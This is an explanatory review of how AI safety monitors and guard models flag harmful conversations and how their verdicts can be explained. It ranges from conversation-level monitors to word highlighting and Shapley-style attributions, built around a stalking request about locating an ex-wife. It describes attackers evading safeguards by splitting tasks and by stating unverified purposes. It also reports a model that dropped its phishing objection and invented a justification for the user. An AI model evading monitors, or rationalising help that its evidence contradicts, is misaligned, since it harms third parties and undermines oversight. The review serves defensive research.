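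This may also be why the guard model Llama Guard 4 reached an AUC of 0.91 on the conversations without unrelated requests, even though it missed nearly all the harmful image sets in the test by Lv and colleagues. The harmless conversations are also ordinary tasks rather than near copies of the harmful ones, and none of them resembles the ex-wife's riddle.

### Is a refused request still a harmful conversation?

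The conversations that end in a refusal come closer to a matched comparison. Each copies a harmful transcript up to some point, and then the assistant declines to continue. When it declined at the first harmful step, monitors that judge overall intent still flagged 82 to 99 percent of these conversations on nine of the ten models used to run the monitors. They usually scored the refusal between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. When refusing, the assistant often says that the requests look like fraud, and the monitors apparently treated this as further evidence of fraud.

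Monitors that judge the assistant's action almost never flagged the refusal itself, but on most models they still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations because of earlier messages.

Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false alarms because the assistant never did the harmful thing. That follows from their definition, but other views are also reasonable. When the assistant declines C, the man has still tried to find a woman who is hiding from him, and a moderator reviewing his account might want to know that. The flag is not useful for a service designed only to stop bad answers.

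Judging content has the opposite weakness on the prompt injection transcripts. All of them contain the malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the assistant ignores it. The intent monitor scored an AUC of 0.52 on these transcripts, which is about chance, while the same model scored 0.985 when it judged the assistant's action. Judging the request and judging the assistance need different monitors, and an explanation has to make clear which judgment it explains.

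### What an explanation could name

If a moderator asks which message made the conversation harmful, one possible answer is the message at which the monitor's score crossed the threshold. This answer is faithful only in that the crossing did trigger the flag. It depends in good part on the threshold, which the service chooses mainly according to how many flags its staff can review. For the same conversations and scores, the third monitor in the table put 43 percent of its first flags in the window at one threshold and 21 percent at another.

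In the water tower conversation, the crossing would ideally come at message C, "Which towns have both?", but a moderator who received only that message would be baffled. No single message answers the moderator's question. A useful explanation would have to cover at least messages A and C and how A changes the meaning of C.

The monitor that works from quotes partly addresses this. First, a model copies out at least five passages relevant to how suspicious the agent is. The model then sees only those passages and the user's opening message, and gives a score. The evidence therefore informs the verdict, whereas in *SentGuard* it comes afterwards. But the quotes don't show which of them affected the score, or whether any two did so only in combination. In a conversation as short as the man's, five quotes would also include nearly everything he and the assistant said.

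By contrast, the version of the sequential monitor that lists hypotheses could name the man's likely goal, but its output doesn't show where that goal became visible. With Gemma 4, it reached an AUC of 0.96, but at most 20 percent of its first flags fell in the window.

### Splitting outside the laboratory

Criminals have spread malicious projects over separate AI sessions and files, in pieces too small to look harmful. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports this finding from research that the security company Cisco Talos published in August 2026. Talos had recovered prompt logs from the computers of attackers who used AI coding assistants from several companies. It found the same pattern across products, and nothing technically sophisticated in how the attackers got past the safeguards.

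A monitor that reads one complete conversation would miss this, because no conversation contains the whole task. Pramod and colleagues point out that when work is divided among several AI agents, watching each agent separately is like reading one message at a time. However, the logs come from people who were already attackers, so they can't show how common splitting is among all users or how often safeguards stopped it.

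In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had staff pose as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and seek help with attacks on people or on the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), all four services refused requests, removed content or suspended accounts, but each also produced, in under 12 hours, information that GAO judged good enough to plan an attack. The report's summary page adds that none of the information was new. The chatbots had put together in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months, so part of the harm came from combining the information.

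GAO says it got past the safeguards with common techniques, but it is unclear whether splitting the request was one of them. The test is therefore better evidence that safeguards can fail in a long conversation after an early refusal than that splitting the request caused the failure.

Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the test, reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. Brinsa contrasts this with GAO's judgement of the conversations as wholes. The contrast suggests that the harm may have come from the combination of responses, but the three might have contained most of what GAO found dangerous. To find out, someone would have to remove those three and read the other 322 together.

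OpenAI has since announced that it will look beyond the current conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, already described training ChatGPT to notice when a conversation turns towards threats. In a post of 30 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company said that if a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information the user could misuse. OpenAI planned to start introducing the change within weeks.

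This policy creates a new problem for explanations. If the man sends A on Monday and asks about the towns in a new chat on Thursday, a service that applied the same policy to stalking could rightly refuse the second request. But nothing in Thursday's chat would show why, so highlighting words in it would not help. The explanation would have to cite Monday's chat, which the man may have forgotten or may not have known the service would consult.

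### Purposes that nobody can check

More conversation history helps a monitor only if what the user says in it is true. The man's request for help with his ex-wife's riddle is harmless if she really sent the photo as a game, and harmful if he made that up. The text is identical in both cases, so no monitor can tell them apart by reading it more carefully.

Talos found that attackers relied on this constantly. Many said that they owned the systems they were attacking, and the assistants often asked for no proof. Mascellino describes a bulk-email operation in which a model first objected that the work resembled phishing. It dropped the objection after one unverified claim about the recipients, then added a justification that the user had not offered. The names of the user's own files, which the model could see, contradicted the stated purpose, but the model's written reasoning supported it.

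A service can avoid the problem by ignoring the user's purpose. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI's new limits on detail about past mass attacks apply whatever reason the user gives. Such a rule is easy to explain and hard to get around by lying, but historians and journalists will receive the same reduced answers as everyone else. It would also fit the water tower case poorly, because a rule against working out places from photos would protect the ex-wife but block many harmless puzzles about holiday photos.

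When purpose matters, an honest explanation would include any assumption behind the verdict, for example by saying that the request is harmless if the riddle is real. None of the monitors in the benchmark is asked to do this. They return either a number or a few sentences and a number.

### The price of reading more

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every message does far more work, and so costs more to run, than one that reads each message once. With messages of equal length, a conversation of N messages requires N(N + 1)/2 message readings instead of N, so 30 messages require 465 readings instead of 30. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is smaller in practice, partly because many monitors give a score only when the assistant acts.

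False alarms are probably the more serious problem. The benchmark lets monitors flag up to 10 percent of harmless conversations, which was the strictest common limit most of them could meet. At 2 percent, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat with Gemma 4 had no workable threshold. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and a monitor catches 95 percent of those while flagging 10 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, it would flag 95 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Moderators would depend heavily on the explanations to find the correct flags.

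Mistakes can also have consequences beyond a refused answer. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats that fixate on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several chats are ended this way. The company says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many referrals were based on a pattern across messages, or how many were mistaken.

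Monitoring across conversations also raises a privacy problem. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a surveillance mechanism, and the description fits better the further back the monitor reads. To connect Monday's chat with Thursday's, a service must keep both and link them to one person. It must do this for everybody, since it can't know in advance whose chats will matter. People tell chatbots about divorces, illnesses and quarrels, and most of those who mention a former wife who has moved away only want to talk about it. An explanation that quotes their old messages also exposes them to a moderator who might otherwise never have read them.

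## What do highlighted words explain well, and where do they stop?

Highlighted words can show a moderator at a glance what caused a flag when the harm lies in a particular phrase. The water tower request has no such phrase. Highlighting words in that request can still pass a common test of faithfulness while missing most of what makes the request harmful.

### Where the marks come from

Some highlights come from people. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) used a word list to collect 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 of the 23 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an average post. Three words, two of them slurs, appear in 30 percent of the hateful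 posts.

Researchers still use the collection as a benchmark, for instance in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), although some of its labels are doubtful. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a new model disagreed with the labels and found problems with 335 of them.

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition called Toxic Spans. It used 10,629 online comments that crowd workers had already judged toxic, and up to seven workers per comment highlighted the parts that made it toxic. Most highlights were single words such as "stupid" and "idiot". A plain list of such words scored an F1 of 65, against 71 for the best of 91 teams. Workers who thought a whole comment was toxic had to tick a box and highlight nothing. Many systems did extremely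 badly on comments without highlights, because they nearly always highlighted at least one word.

Other researchers compute highlights after the verdict. LIME, a widely used method, runs the classifier on many copies of a text with random words missing, then fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. SHAP estimates Shapley values instead. Gunturi, Ding and Rho (2023) use a third method in *ToxVis*, colouring each word by how strongly the verdict responds to it. Their tool covers implicit as well as explicit hate, but they test only the accuracy of its verdicts, not the colours. In the Toxic Spans competition, the best method of this kind scored 60, lower than the word list.

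Models can also learn from examples which words to mark, as most of the competing teams' systems did, but this does not always beat a word list either. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) tested systems on comments from sources they had not trained on. Language models found fewer of the openly toxic words than word lists did, and they also tended to mark the target of an insult as part of the insult.

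### Deleting the marked words, or keeping only them

Agreement with human marks shows only that a highlight is plausible. Two other tests check whether the marked words affect the verdict. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an early formal statement of the conditions behind these tests, and Mathew and colleagues use the following versions. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its verdict on the full text x, r the marked words, and x∖r the text without them.

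Deletion score = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Keep-only score = m(x) − m(r)

A good highlight has two properties, which researchers call comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness means the verdict weakens when the marked words are deleted, which gives a high deletion score. Sufficiency means the marked words alone produce almost the same verdict, which gives a keep-only score near zero.

Suppose a guard judges every version of the water tower request correctly. It gives the full request a 0.95 probability of being harmful and every harmless version 0.05. Its explanation marks only sentence A, about the ex-wife's wish for secrecy. Deleting A leaves a harmless puzzle, so the probability falls to 0.05, giving an excellent deletion score of 0.90. Keeping only A leaves no request at all, so the probability is again 0.05 and the keep-only score is also 0.90, when it should be close to zero.

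Marking only B or only C gives the same scores. Three highlights with no words in common would each do very well on the deletion test, and a developer who ran only that test could accept any of them as the explanation. A highlight passes both tests only if it covers all three sentences, which make up the whole message. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* prevents highlighting everything by requiring the marked words to be few and to form continuous stretches. Without this condition, marking everything would always pass the keep-only test. No choice of sentences in the water tower request meets all the conditions.

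The results differ for ordinary hate speech. Mathew and colleagues used LIME to pick the five most important tokens for a BERT classifier. Deleting those tokens lowered the probability of the classifier's verdict by 0.44 on average, while keeping only those tokens lowered it by 0.008. Increases and decreases can cancel out in the second average, but it suggests that five tokens were usually almost enough to produce the verdict. This is to be expected, because researchers found the posts by searching for particular words.

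The two tests can also give each word two scores. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I hate women". The word "women" should be necessary for a verdict of hate speech, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, because people often mention women without expressing hate. To calculate the scores, the researchers replace words with fluent text from a language model. Deleting words often leaves a broken sentence unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and that can change the verdict.

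One study found that a single score can hide a serious fault in a classifier. Two classifiers gave the word "Muslims" nearly the same average SHAP score in hateful sentences, 0.39 and 0.37. The first, for which the word's sufficiency was 0.82, wrongly flagged 78 percent of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims. The second, for which it was 0.41, flagged 22 percent.

For the water tower request, a correct guard would give each sentence high necessity and low sufficiency. From that pattern, a moderator could at least see that the verdict depends on several parts of the request, but not how those parts fit together.

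The words people mark don't always pass the tests either. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied these tests to six collections of texts, including reviews and comments. With the most accurate model in the study, deleting the marked words lowered the probability of the verdict by only about 0.3 to 0.5. In one comment, the annotator marked one personal attack and missed a second. Deleting the marked attack changed the probability by 0.001, because the unmarked attack was enough for the verdict.

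Carton and colleagues also found that results depend on how a model classifies an empty text. If it classifies empty text as harmless, then a harmless comment keeps its label after every word is removed, so even an empty highlight passes the keep-only test. They correct for this by comparing each score with the change in the model's output between the full text and no text.

### LEG and its borrowed marks

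*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) applies highlighting to chatbot requests. Its guard model, LEG, labels each request, and every word in it, as safe or unsafe. One small network feeds both outputs. The largest version has 304 million parameters, whereas many guard models have several billion.

The available collections of requests had verdicts but no word labels, so the researchers got the labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For each request, they asked GPT-4o-mini why it was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, each time requesting a list of the words responsible. One of the two questions always makes a false assumption, and language models tend to go along with whatever a question assumes. The researchers therefore kept word labels only when GPT-4o-mini gave the correct verdict both times, and only for words that appeared in both lists.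 They used the remaining requests only for training on verdicts.

One of their examples is a request for help to "hack into an account and steal personal data". GPT-4o-mini called it unsafe both times, listing "hack into" and "steal personal data" one time and "hack", "steal personal data" and "account" the other. The final labels were "hack" and "steal personal data".

This method produced word labels for only 65.7 percent of the requests in the AEGIS2.0 collection and 66.7 percent of those in the WildGuardMix collection. The remaining third are presumably the requests whose danger or harmlessness is hardest to see, and they likely include requests like the one about the water tower. Even if GPT-4o-mini judged that request correctly both times, it might list "asked our friends not to tell me" in one answer and "which towns" in the other, and the two lists would not overlap.

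LEG's training also gives extra weight to words with a bad or good record. The weight for a word is

δ = |s − u| / (s + u + ε)

where s and u are the numbers of times the word occurs in safe and unsafe contexts in the training data, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight applies only if the word's label in the current request matches its usual role. "Kill" therefore gets extra weight in "How to kill someone?" and none in "How to kill a computer process?" If a label marked "ferry" as unsafe in the water tower request, it would get none, because ferries nearly always appear in safe requests. LEG could still learn the word's role from its context, but this part of the training would not help. The effect is modest in any case: the full training method did better than a version without these weights in 22 of 36 comparisons.

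### How good are LEG's highlights?

On AEGIS2.0, LEG's highlights reached an F1 of 79.6, against 45.9 for SHAP and 31.7 for LIME. The comparison favours LEG because the highlights were scored against GPT-4o-mini's word labels, and LEG was trained on labels from the same source. SHAP and LIME explained a separate classifier trained without word labels. If that classifier relied on words GPT-4o-mini had not marked, a faithful explanation of it would score badly.

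A small human check gives a better idea of the quality. One expert marked the unsafe words in 50 requests from each of three collections. On the AEGIS2.0 sample, LEG scored 66.1 against the expert's marks, well below 79.6 but above the 53.3 of its teacher, GPT-4o-mini. Most disagreements between the expert and GPT-4o-mini were about where a phrase ends. GPT-4o-mini often left out the victim, marking "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone".

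A mid-sized LEG's highlights scored 47.7 on copyright violations, the lowest of 14 categories, even though its verdicts on those requests reached an F1 of 87.3. This may be because a request for protected text need not contain any suspicious word.

Islam and Surdeanu also ran the deletion test. They masked the words that LEG was most confident were unsafe, then measured the F1 of its verdicts again. The results for the largest version were:

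| Trained on | Tested on | Full text | One word masked | Three words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 37.8 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 77.7 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 78.7 | 72.4 | 61.9 |

The researchers conclude that LEG's explanations are faithful. The first row supports this fairly well, since masking three words lowered the score by 50 points, but in the second row the same masking lowered it by only 10. The other two rows suggest that both the test requests and the training data affect the size of the drop. Scores fell less on WildGuardMix requests whichever collection LEG had trained on, and they fell less on either set of requests when LEG had trained on WildGuardMix.

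Redundant cues are one likely reason. WildGuardMix includes adversarial requests, and if these are long or repetitive, other suspicious words remain after three are masked, like the second personal attack in the comment that Carton and colleagues examined. The highlights may also be less faithful on WildGuardMix. LEG's verdict and highlights come from the same network, but its design doesn't force the verdict to depend on the highlighted words. LEG may also have learned from WildGuardMix to treat damaged text as suspicious, in which case masking would leave many verdicts unchanged regardless of how much the masked words had contributed.

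Combined harm is a poor explanation for the small drop. If several parts were all necessary, masking any one of them would reverse the verdict, and the score would fall steeply. Combined harm could produce the second row only if LEG marked words outside the combination.

The keep-only test could separate some of these possibilities. The marked words alone should preserve the verdict if the cues are redundant, but not if the highlights are unfaithful. Islam and Surdeanu used only the deletion test, so the first row shows that the verdicts on AEGIS2.0 depend on the marked words, but not that those words are enough. A highlight on one sentence of the water tower request would do just as well on the deletion test. Masking three random words for comparison would also have shown how much of the drop comes simply from damaging the text.

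### REMEDy's actions, targets and false alarms

The strongest case for span explanations is REMEDy, a collection of 6,011 requests by Piano and colleagues, half of them unsafe. It marks harmful actions, their targets and misleading but harmless phrases. People annotated the first 1,000 requests by hand, then corrected the marks a language model proposed for the rest. Another model wrote about 12 percent of the requests, as paraphrases to fill out the rarer categories.

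The marks have more structure than those in HateXplain. They cover 14 categories of harmful content and six of targets, and one marked span can sit inside another. In "Explain how to steal from a church", the annotators mark "steal from a church" as a crime and "church" as its target. A moderator can see from these marks what the user wants to do and to whom, which a highlight on "steal" alone would not show. The annotators also mark "kill the lights" as harmless.

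Piano and colleagues trained several language models to give a verdict and labelled spans. The best, a version of Google's Gemma 2, reached an F1 of 0.84 for finding spans and 0.77 for also giving them the right category. A span counted as found if it overlapped enough with the annotators' span. GPT-4o-mini, given instructions and a few examples, scored 0.63 and 0.41.

The training appeared to help with conversations too, even though REMEDy contains only single messages. On *CoSafe*, where the last question refers back to a harmful subject, accuracy rose by 10 to 30 percentage points across three models. But the comparison is with the same models before any training, so the gain may come from the verdict labels and not from the spans. *CoSafe* also has no harmless conversations, so a model can raise its accuracy just by rejecting more.

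Seven annotators then rated the trained Gemma model's spans for 100 malicious requests. The spans averaged 2.89 out of 3 for what the paper calls faithfulness and 2.94 for how clear they were without the full request. Incorrect or irrelevant spans were rare. However, the first rating measures plausibility, meaning whether the spans justify the verdict to a reader, rather than faithfulness. It is still a good result for moderators, who need to understand a request more than they need to understand the model.

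### A combination has no label

REMEDy's guidelines define malicious spans as "explicit mentions" of harmful or forbidden actions, behaviours or entities. The water tower request contains none, because no sentence in it mentions a harmful act. The ex-wife does not qualify as a target either, because a target in REMEDy is the recipient or object of a malicious action, and the text mentions no such action.

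The "harmless" label covers the opposite case, a phrase that looks dangerous but isn't. No label means "harmless alone, harmful with that". Nesting can't show the connection either. It works for the church example because "church" lies inside "steal from a church", but sentences A and C are separate, and any single span that contains both also contains B.

An annotator could mark the entire message as a crime. The mark would be accurate in a way and would pass both tests, but it would add only the category to what a moderator already knew from the verdict. Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, noticed the same pattern in HateXplain, where people tend to mark the whole sentence when the hate is implicit.

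This also causes a problem for training. Mathew and colleagues trained some models to match their attention, the weight they give each word, to the human marks. For a normal post of n words, the target is 1/n for every word. If people mark every word of a hateful post equally, the target is the same, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, the marks no longer distinguish the hateful post from a normal one. The instruction in Toxic Spans to highlight nothing when the whole comment is toxic loses the same information by leaving the comment unmarked.

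In some systems, this limit also affects the verdict. Piano and colleagues also trained two smaller models that only extract spans, and they classified a request as malicious if the model found at least one malicious span and as benign otherwise. This rule makes the water tower request benign unless the model marks text that the guidelines tell annotators not to mark.

The rule still gave F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on REMEDy's test requests, so nearly all of the harmful ones must contain something to mark. On WildGuardMix's adversarial requests, the two models scored only 0.49 and 0.56. Trained language models that gave a separate verdict scored 0.71 to 0.79. They are also much larger, so the rule may not be the main reason for the gap.

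Even with perfect highlights, a moderator would struggle to tell the request from its harmless counterpart, the ex-wife's riddle, because "ex-wife", "photo", "blue water tower" and "which towns" appear in both. Highlighting "asked our friends not to tell me" would help, because that phrase is missing from the riddle. But the moderator would still have to work out why a request for privacy makes a question about ferries dangerous.

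Splitting the man's request over three messages makes highlighting even less useful, because a model that follows the guidelines has nothing to mark in any of them. Piano and colleagues argue that spans let moderators quickly find the problem in a long conversation, and this is surely right when someone asks for something openly harmful in the middle of harmless chat.

### Better as training than as explanation

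Training a classifier on the words people marked can improve its decisions without consistently improving its highlights. Mathew and colleagues found that this training made a BERT classifier slightly more accurate (69.8 instead of 69.0 percent) and less biased. Its score for separating toxic from normal posts about the same group rose from 0.76 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. But its attention matched the human marks less closely, with an F1 of 0.41 instead of 0.50, and did worse on both the deletion and keep-only tests. Highlights from LIME improved on both tests but also matched the human marks less closely.

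LEG's results point the same way for requests. Training its largest version on AEGIS2.0 with word labels barely changed its verdicts on that collection, where F1 was 87.5 with the labels and 87.4 without. But on ToxicChat, a collection of requests from real users, the labels raised F1 from 61.2 to 70.0.

For REMEDy, Piano and colleagues trained the same models in three ways: with verdict labels only, with malicious and target spans added, and with harmless spans added as well. The spans made little difference on ordinary collections of harmful requests. Their main benefit appeared on OR-Bench-hard, which consists of safe requests that look dangerous:

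| Model | Verdict labels only | Plus malicious and target spans | Plus harmless spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 73% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 69% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68% | 64% | 82% |

The figures are the shares of safe requests that each model accepted. Llama and Gemma gained most from the harmless spans, while Mistral barely changed. Gemma's gain is less certain than it looks, because the paper's main results list the fully trained model at 75 percent on the same benchmark.

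These gains come from examples in which context makes an alarming phrase harmless. Explaining the water tower request would require examples of the reverse, in which context makes an ordinary phrase harmful. Annotators could supply these by marking A and C and recording that A changes what the user is asking for in C, but neither HateXplain's highlights nor REMEDy's nested labels provide that kind of link between two spans.

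## Why do separate word scores lose a combination, and can scoring groups repair it?

Shapley values are among the most widely used attributions, but they give the water tower request the same scores as messages that are harmful in quite different ways.

### Four rules with the same scores

In game theory, the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among the players. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) describes the calculation as a process that adds the parts of an input one at a time, in random order, and credits each part with the resulting change in the model's output. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

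The parts are the three sentences of the request: A (the ex-wife's wish for secrecy), B (the photo) and C (the question about towns). Let v(S) be the guard's verdict on a version that contains only the sentences in S, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the guard judges every version correctly, v is 1 for the full request and 0 for the other seven versions, including the empty one. When the sentences are added one at a time, in any order, the verdict therefore changes only when the last one is added, and that sentence gets all the credit.

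| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A message might contain three separate threats, any one of which is enough for a harmful verdict. The first threat added gets all the credit, and each comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each scores 1/3. If it takes two parts to reach that verdict, and any two are enough, the second one added gets the credit, and each part again scores 1/3. The scores are also the same for a guard that adds 1/3 to its output for each part present.

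Shapley values always add up to the total change in the output, and parts that play interchangeable roles always get equal values. If a rule treats three parts alike and its output goes from 0 to 1, each part must therefore get a third. The Shapley value is the only method that has both these properties and the two others Dhamdhere and colleagues list, so any other way of scoring parts separately lacks at least one of the four.

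A moderator who receives three scores of 1/3 can't tell whether removing one sentence would make the message harmless or make no difference. Separate scores work much better when one part alone determines the verdict. If a faulty guard reacts only to the word "ex-wife", sentence A scores 1 and the others score 0, which is what the developer needs to know.

### Checking the scores against deletions

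One can read an attribution as a prediction of how much the output will fall if a part is deleted. If several parts are deleted, the predicted fall is the sum of their scores. All seven ways of deleting one or more parts of the water tower request take the verdict from 1 to 0. The table gives the predicted fall for three explanations, with the size of the error in brackets.

| Deleted | Actual fall | One third each | One half each | One group of three |
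|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 (2/3) | 1/2 (1/2) | 1 (0) |
| B | 1 | 1/3 (2/3) | 1/2 (1/2) | 1 (0) |
| C | 1 | 1/3 (2/3) | 1/2 (1/2) | 1 (0) |
| A and B | 1 | 2/3 (1/3) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| A and C | 1 | 2/3 (1/3) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| B and C | 1 | 2/3 (1/3) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| All three | 1 | 1 (0) | 3/2 (1/2) | 1 (0) |
| Total miss | | 3 | 2 | 0 |

No separate scores give a smaller total miss than one half each. Because the rule treats the sentences alike, replacing unequal scores with their average never increases the total miss, so we need to check only equal scores. If each sentence scores a, the total is 3|1 − a| + 3|1 − 2a| + |1 − 3a|, which is smallest at a = 1/2. But these scores add up to 1.5, more than the verdict they are supposed to divide, so even the best separate scores are an odd explanation.

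In the last column, the group {A, B, C} has a single score of 1, which is lost if any member is missing. This scoring predicts all seven deletions correctly.

When the test instead adds sentences to an empty text, the most accurate separate scores are 0 for every sentence, which explains nothing. These scores are wrong only when all three sentences are present, whereas scores of 1/3 again miss by a total of 3.

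### What Sum-of-Parts proves

In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) study this problem for inputs of any size. They prove lower bounds on the total miss of separate scores under two rules. For deletions, the rule extends the one in the water tower request to d parts that are all needed. For additions, the rule is the sum of two combinations that share some parts. Each bound is the solution of a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and the theorems contain no formula for how it grows with d.

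The exponential growth is a conjecture. You et al. solved the problem numerically for up to 20 parts and found that exponential curves fitted the results. The curve for deletions, −1.030 + e^(−1.171 + 0.665d), fits closely overall but loosely for small inputs. At d = 3 it gives about 1.25, while the true minimum is 2.

The exponential growth in the total miss is also less serious than it sounds, because the number of possible deletions doubles with every added part. For 20 parts, the curve gives a total miss of about 185,000 over 1,048,575 deletions, or 0.18 per deletion, compared with 0.29 for three parts. But the misses on single-part deletions are a serious problem. With 20 needed parts, the best separate scores are about 0.1 each, so they predict that deleting one part will barely matter, when it removes the harm completely. A user whose request the service has blocked is most likely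 to ask about this kind of change.

The theorem for groups is much stronger. If a rule is a sum of m products of parts, then scores for at most m groups are enough to predict the effect of every deletion and every addition without error. The proof uses one group for each product, with the product's value as the group's score. However, this assumes that the products are already known, and the wrong groups can be as misleading as separate scores.

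The system that You and colleagues built has to learn its groups. A trained component selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the input. An existing model, which stays unchanged, scores each group separately, and another trained component weights each score. The output is the sum of the weighted scores, so the explanation is faithful in the sense that these terms produce the output.

This makes the system less accurate than the original model. On MultiRC, a collection of reading comprehension questions, the error rate rose from 31.8 to 36.6 percent, and on a set of images it rose from 9.7 to 26.7 percent. The groups also did not look much like human explanations of the texts. Their overlap with the evidence people had marked in MultiRC was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for the top words from LIME. In the water tower request, a fifth of the text is about six words, and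 a useful group would have to draw them from all three sentences.

### Scores that mislead about a single feature

Attributions can fail even without a combination. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who uses a feature's score to infer how the model responds to small changes in that feature, such as whether the output would rise or fall, or whether the feature matters at all.

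The main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for some baseline inputs. In a linear method, if the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the input. According to the theorem, no test based only on such scores can guarantee better results than random guessing.

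This happens because the scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the input, near the baselines. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any behaviour close to the input and any score, one can construct a model that has both by changing its behaviour elsewhere. A feature can therefore score zero and still have a strong local effect, or have a positive score even though the output falls as the feature rises.

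The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few distinct values. It also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to allow the bending, as neural networks usually are. Because it is a worst-case result, it doesn't mean that every SHAP score is no better than chance. Still, when Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance.

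The theorem does not apply to the tables above, because each sentence in them has only two values, present or absent. It is more relevant to a moderation system that also uses numbers, such as the age of an account. The paper's practical advice to decide exactly what you want to know, then run the model on the changed inputs, applies to both cases. For three sentences, testing every combination takes only eight runs.

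### Giving scores to combinations

The eight verdicts fully describe how the guard responds to the presence or absence of the three sentences. Each verdict can also be written as a sum of terms that shows the effects of combinations separately. The term for a single sentence is the verdict on that sentence alone. The term for a pair is the verdict on the pair minus the terms for its two sentences, and the term for the triple is the verdict on all three minus all the smaller terms.

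| Rule | Each single part | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two suffice | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Any one suffices | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Plain average | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The four rules now look different. The negative terms correct for double counting. When any two parts suffice, the three pairs contribute 3 in total, so the triple has to contribute −2 to bring the total to 1.

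The table also shows how Shapley values lose the combination. They divide each term equally among its members and add up each member's shares. If any two parts suffice, each part receives half of two pairs and a third of −2, which comes to 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3. If all three are needed, each part receives a third of 1. The scores are the same in both cases, so they don't show which terms they came from.

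Scoring groups is a good repair for combined harm but a clumsy way to describe redundant cues. Combined harm needs only one group, which a moderator can read at a glance. The rule "any one suffices" needs seven groups, some with negative scores, although anybody could state it in a sentence. With ten interchangeable cues, it would need 1,023. A long abusive message may well contain many such cues.

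The full expansion has 2ⁿ − 1 terms for n parts, or more than a billion for a text of 30 words. Many methods therefore score only groups up to a fixed size, often pairs, and have to assign the effects of larger groups to the scores they keep. Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley-Taylor index, in which a single part's score is the effect it has alone and each pair gets an equal share of the effect of every larger group that contains it. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, instead require the single and pair scores to add up to the full verdict, and choose the ones that together best predict the output for all versions of the input.

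Stopping at pairs gives these scores for the four rules:

| Rule | Shapley-Taylor, single | Shapley-Taylor, pair | Faith-Shap, single | Faith-Shap, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Any two suffice | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Any one suffices | 1 | −2/3 | 5/6 | −1/2 |
| Plain average | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

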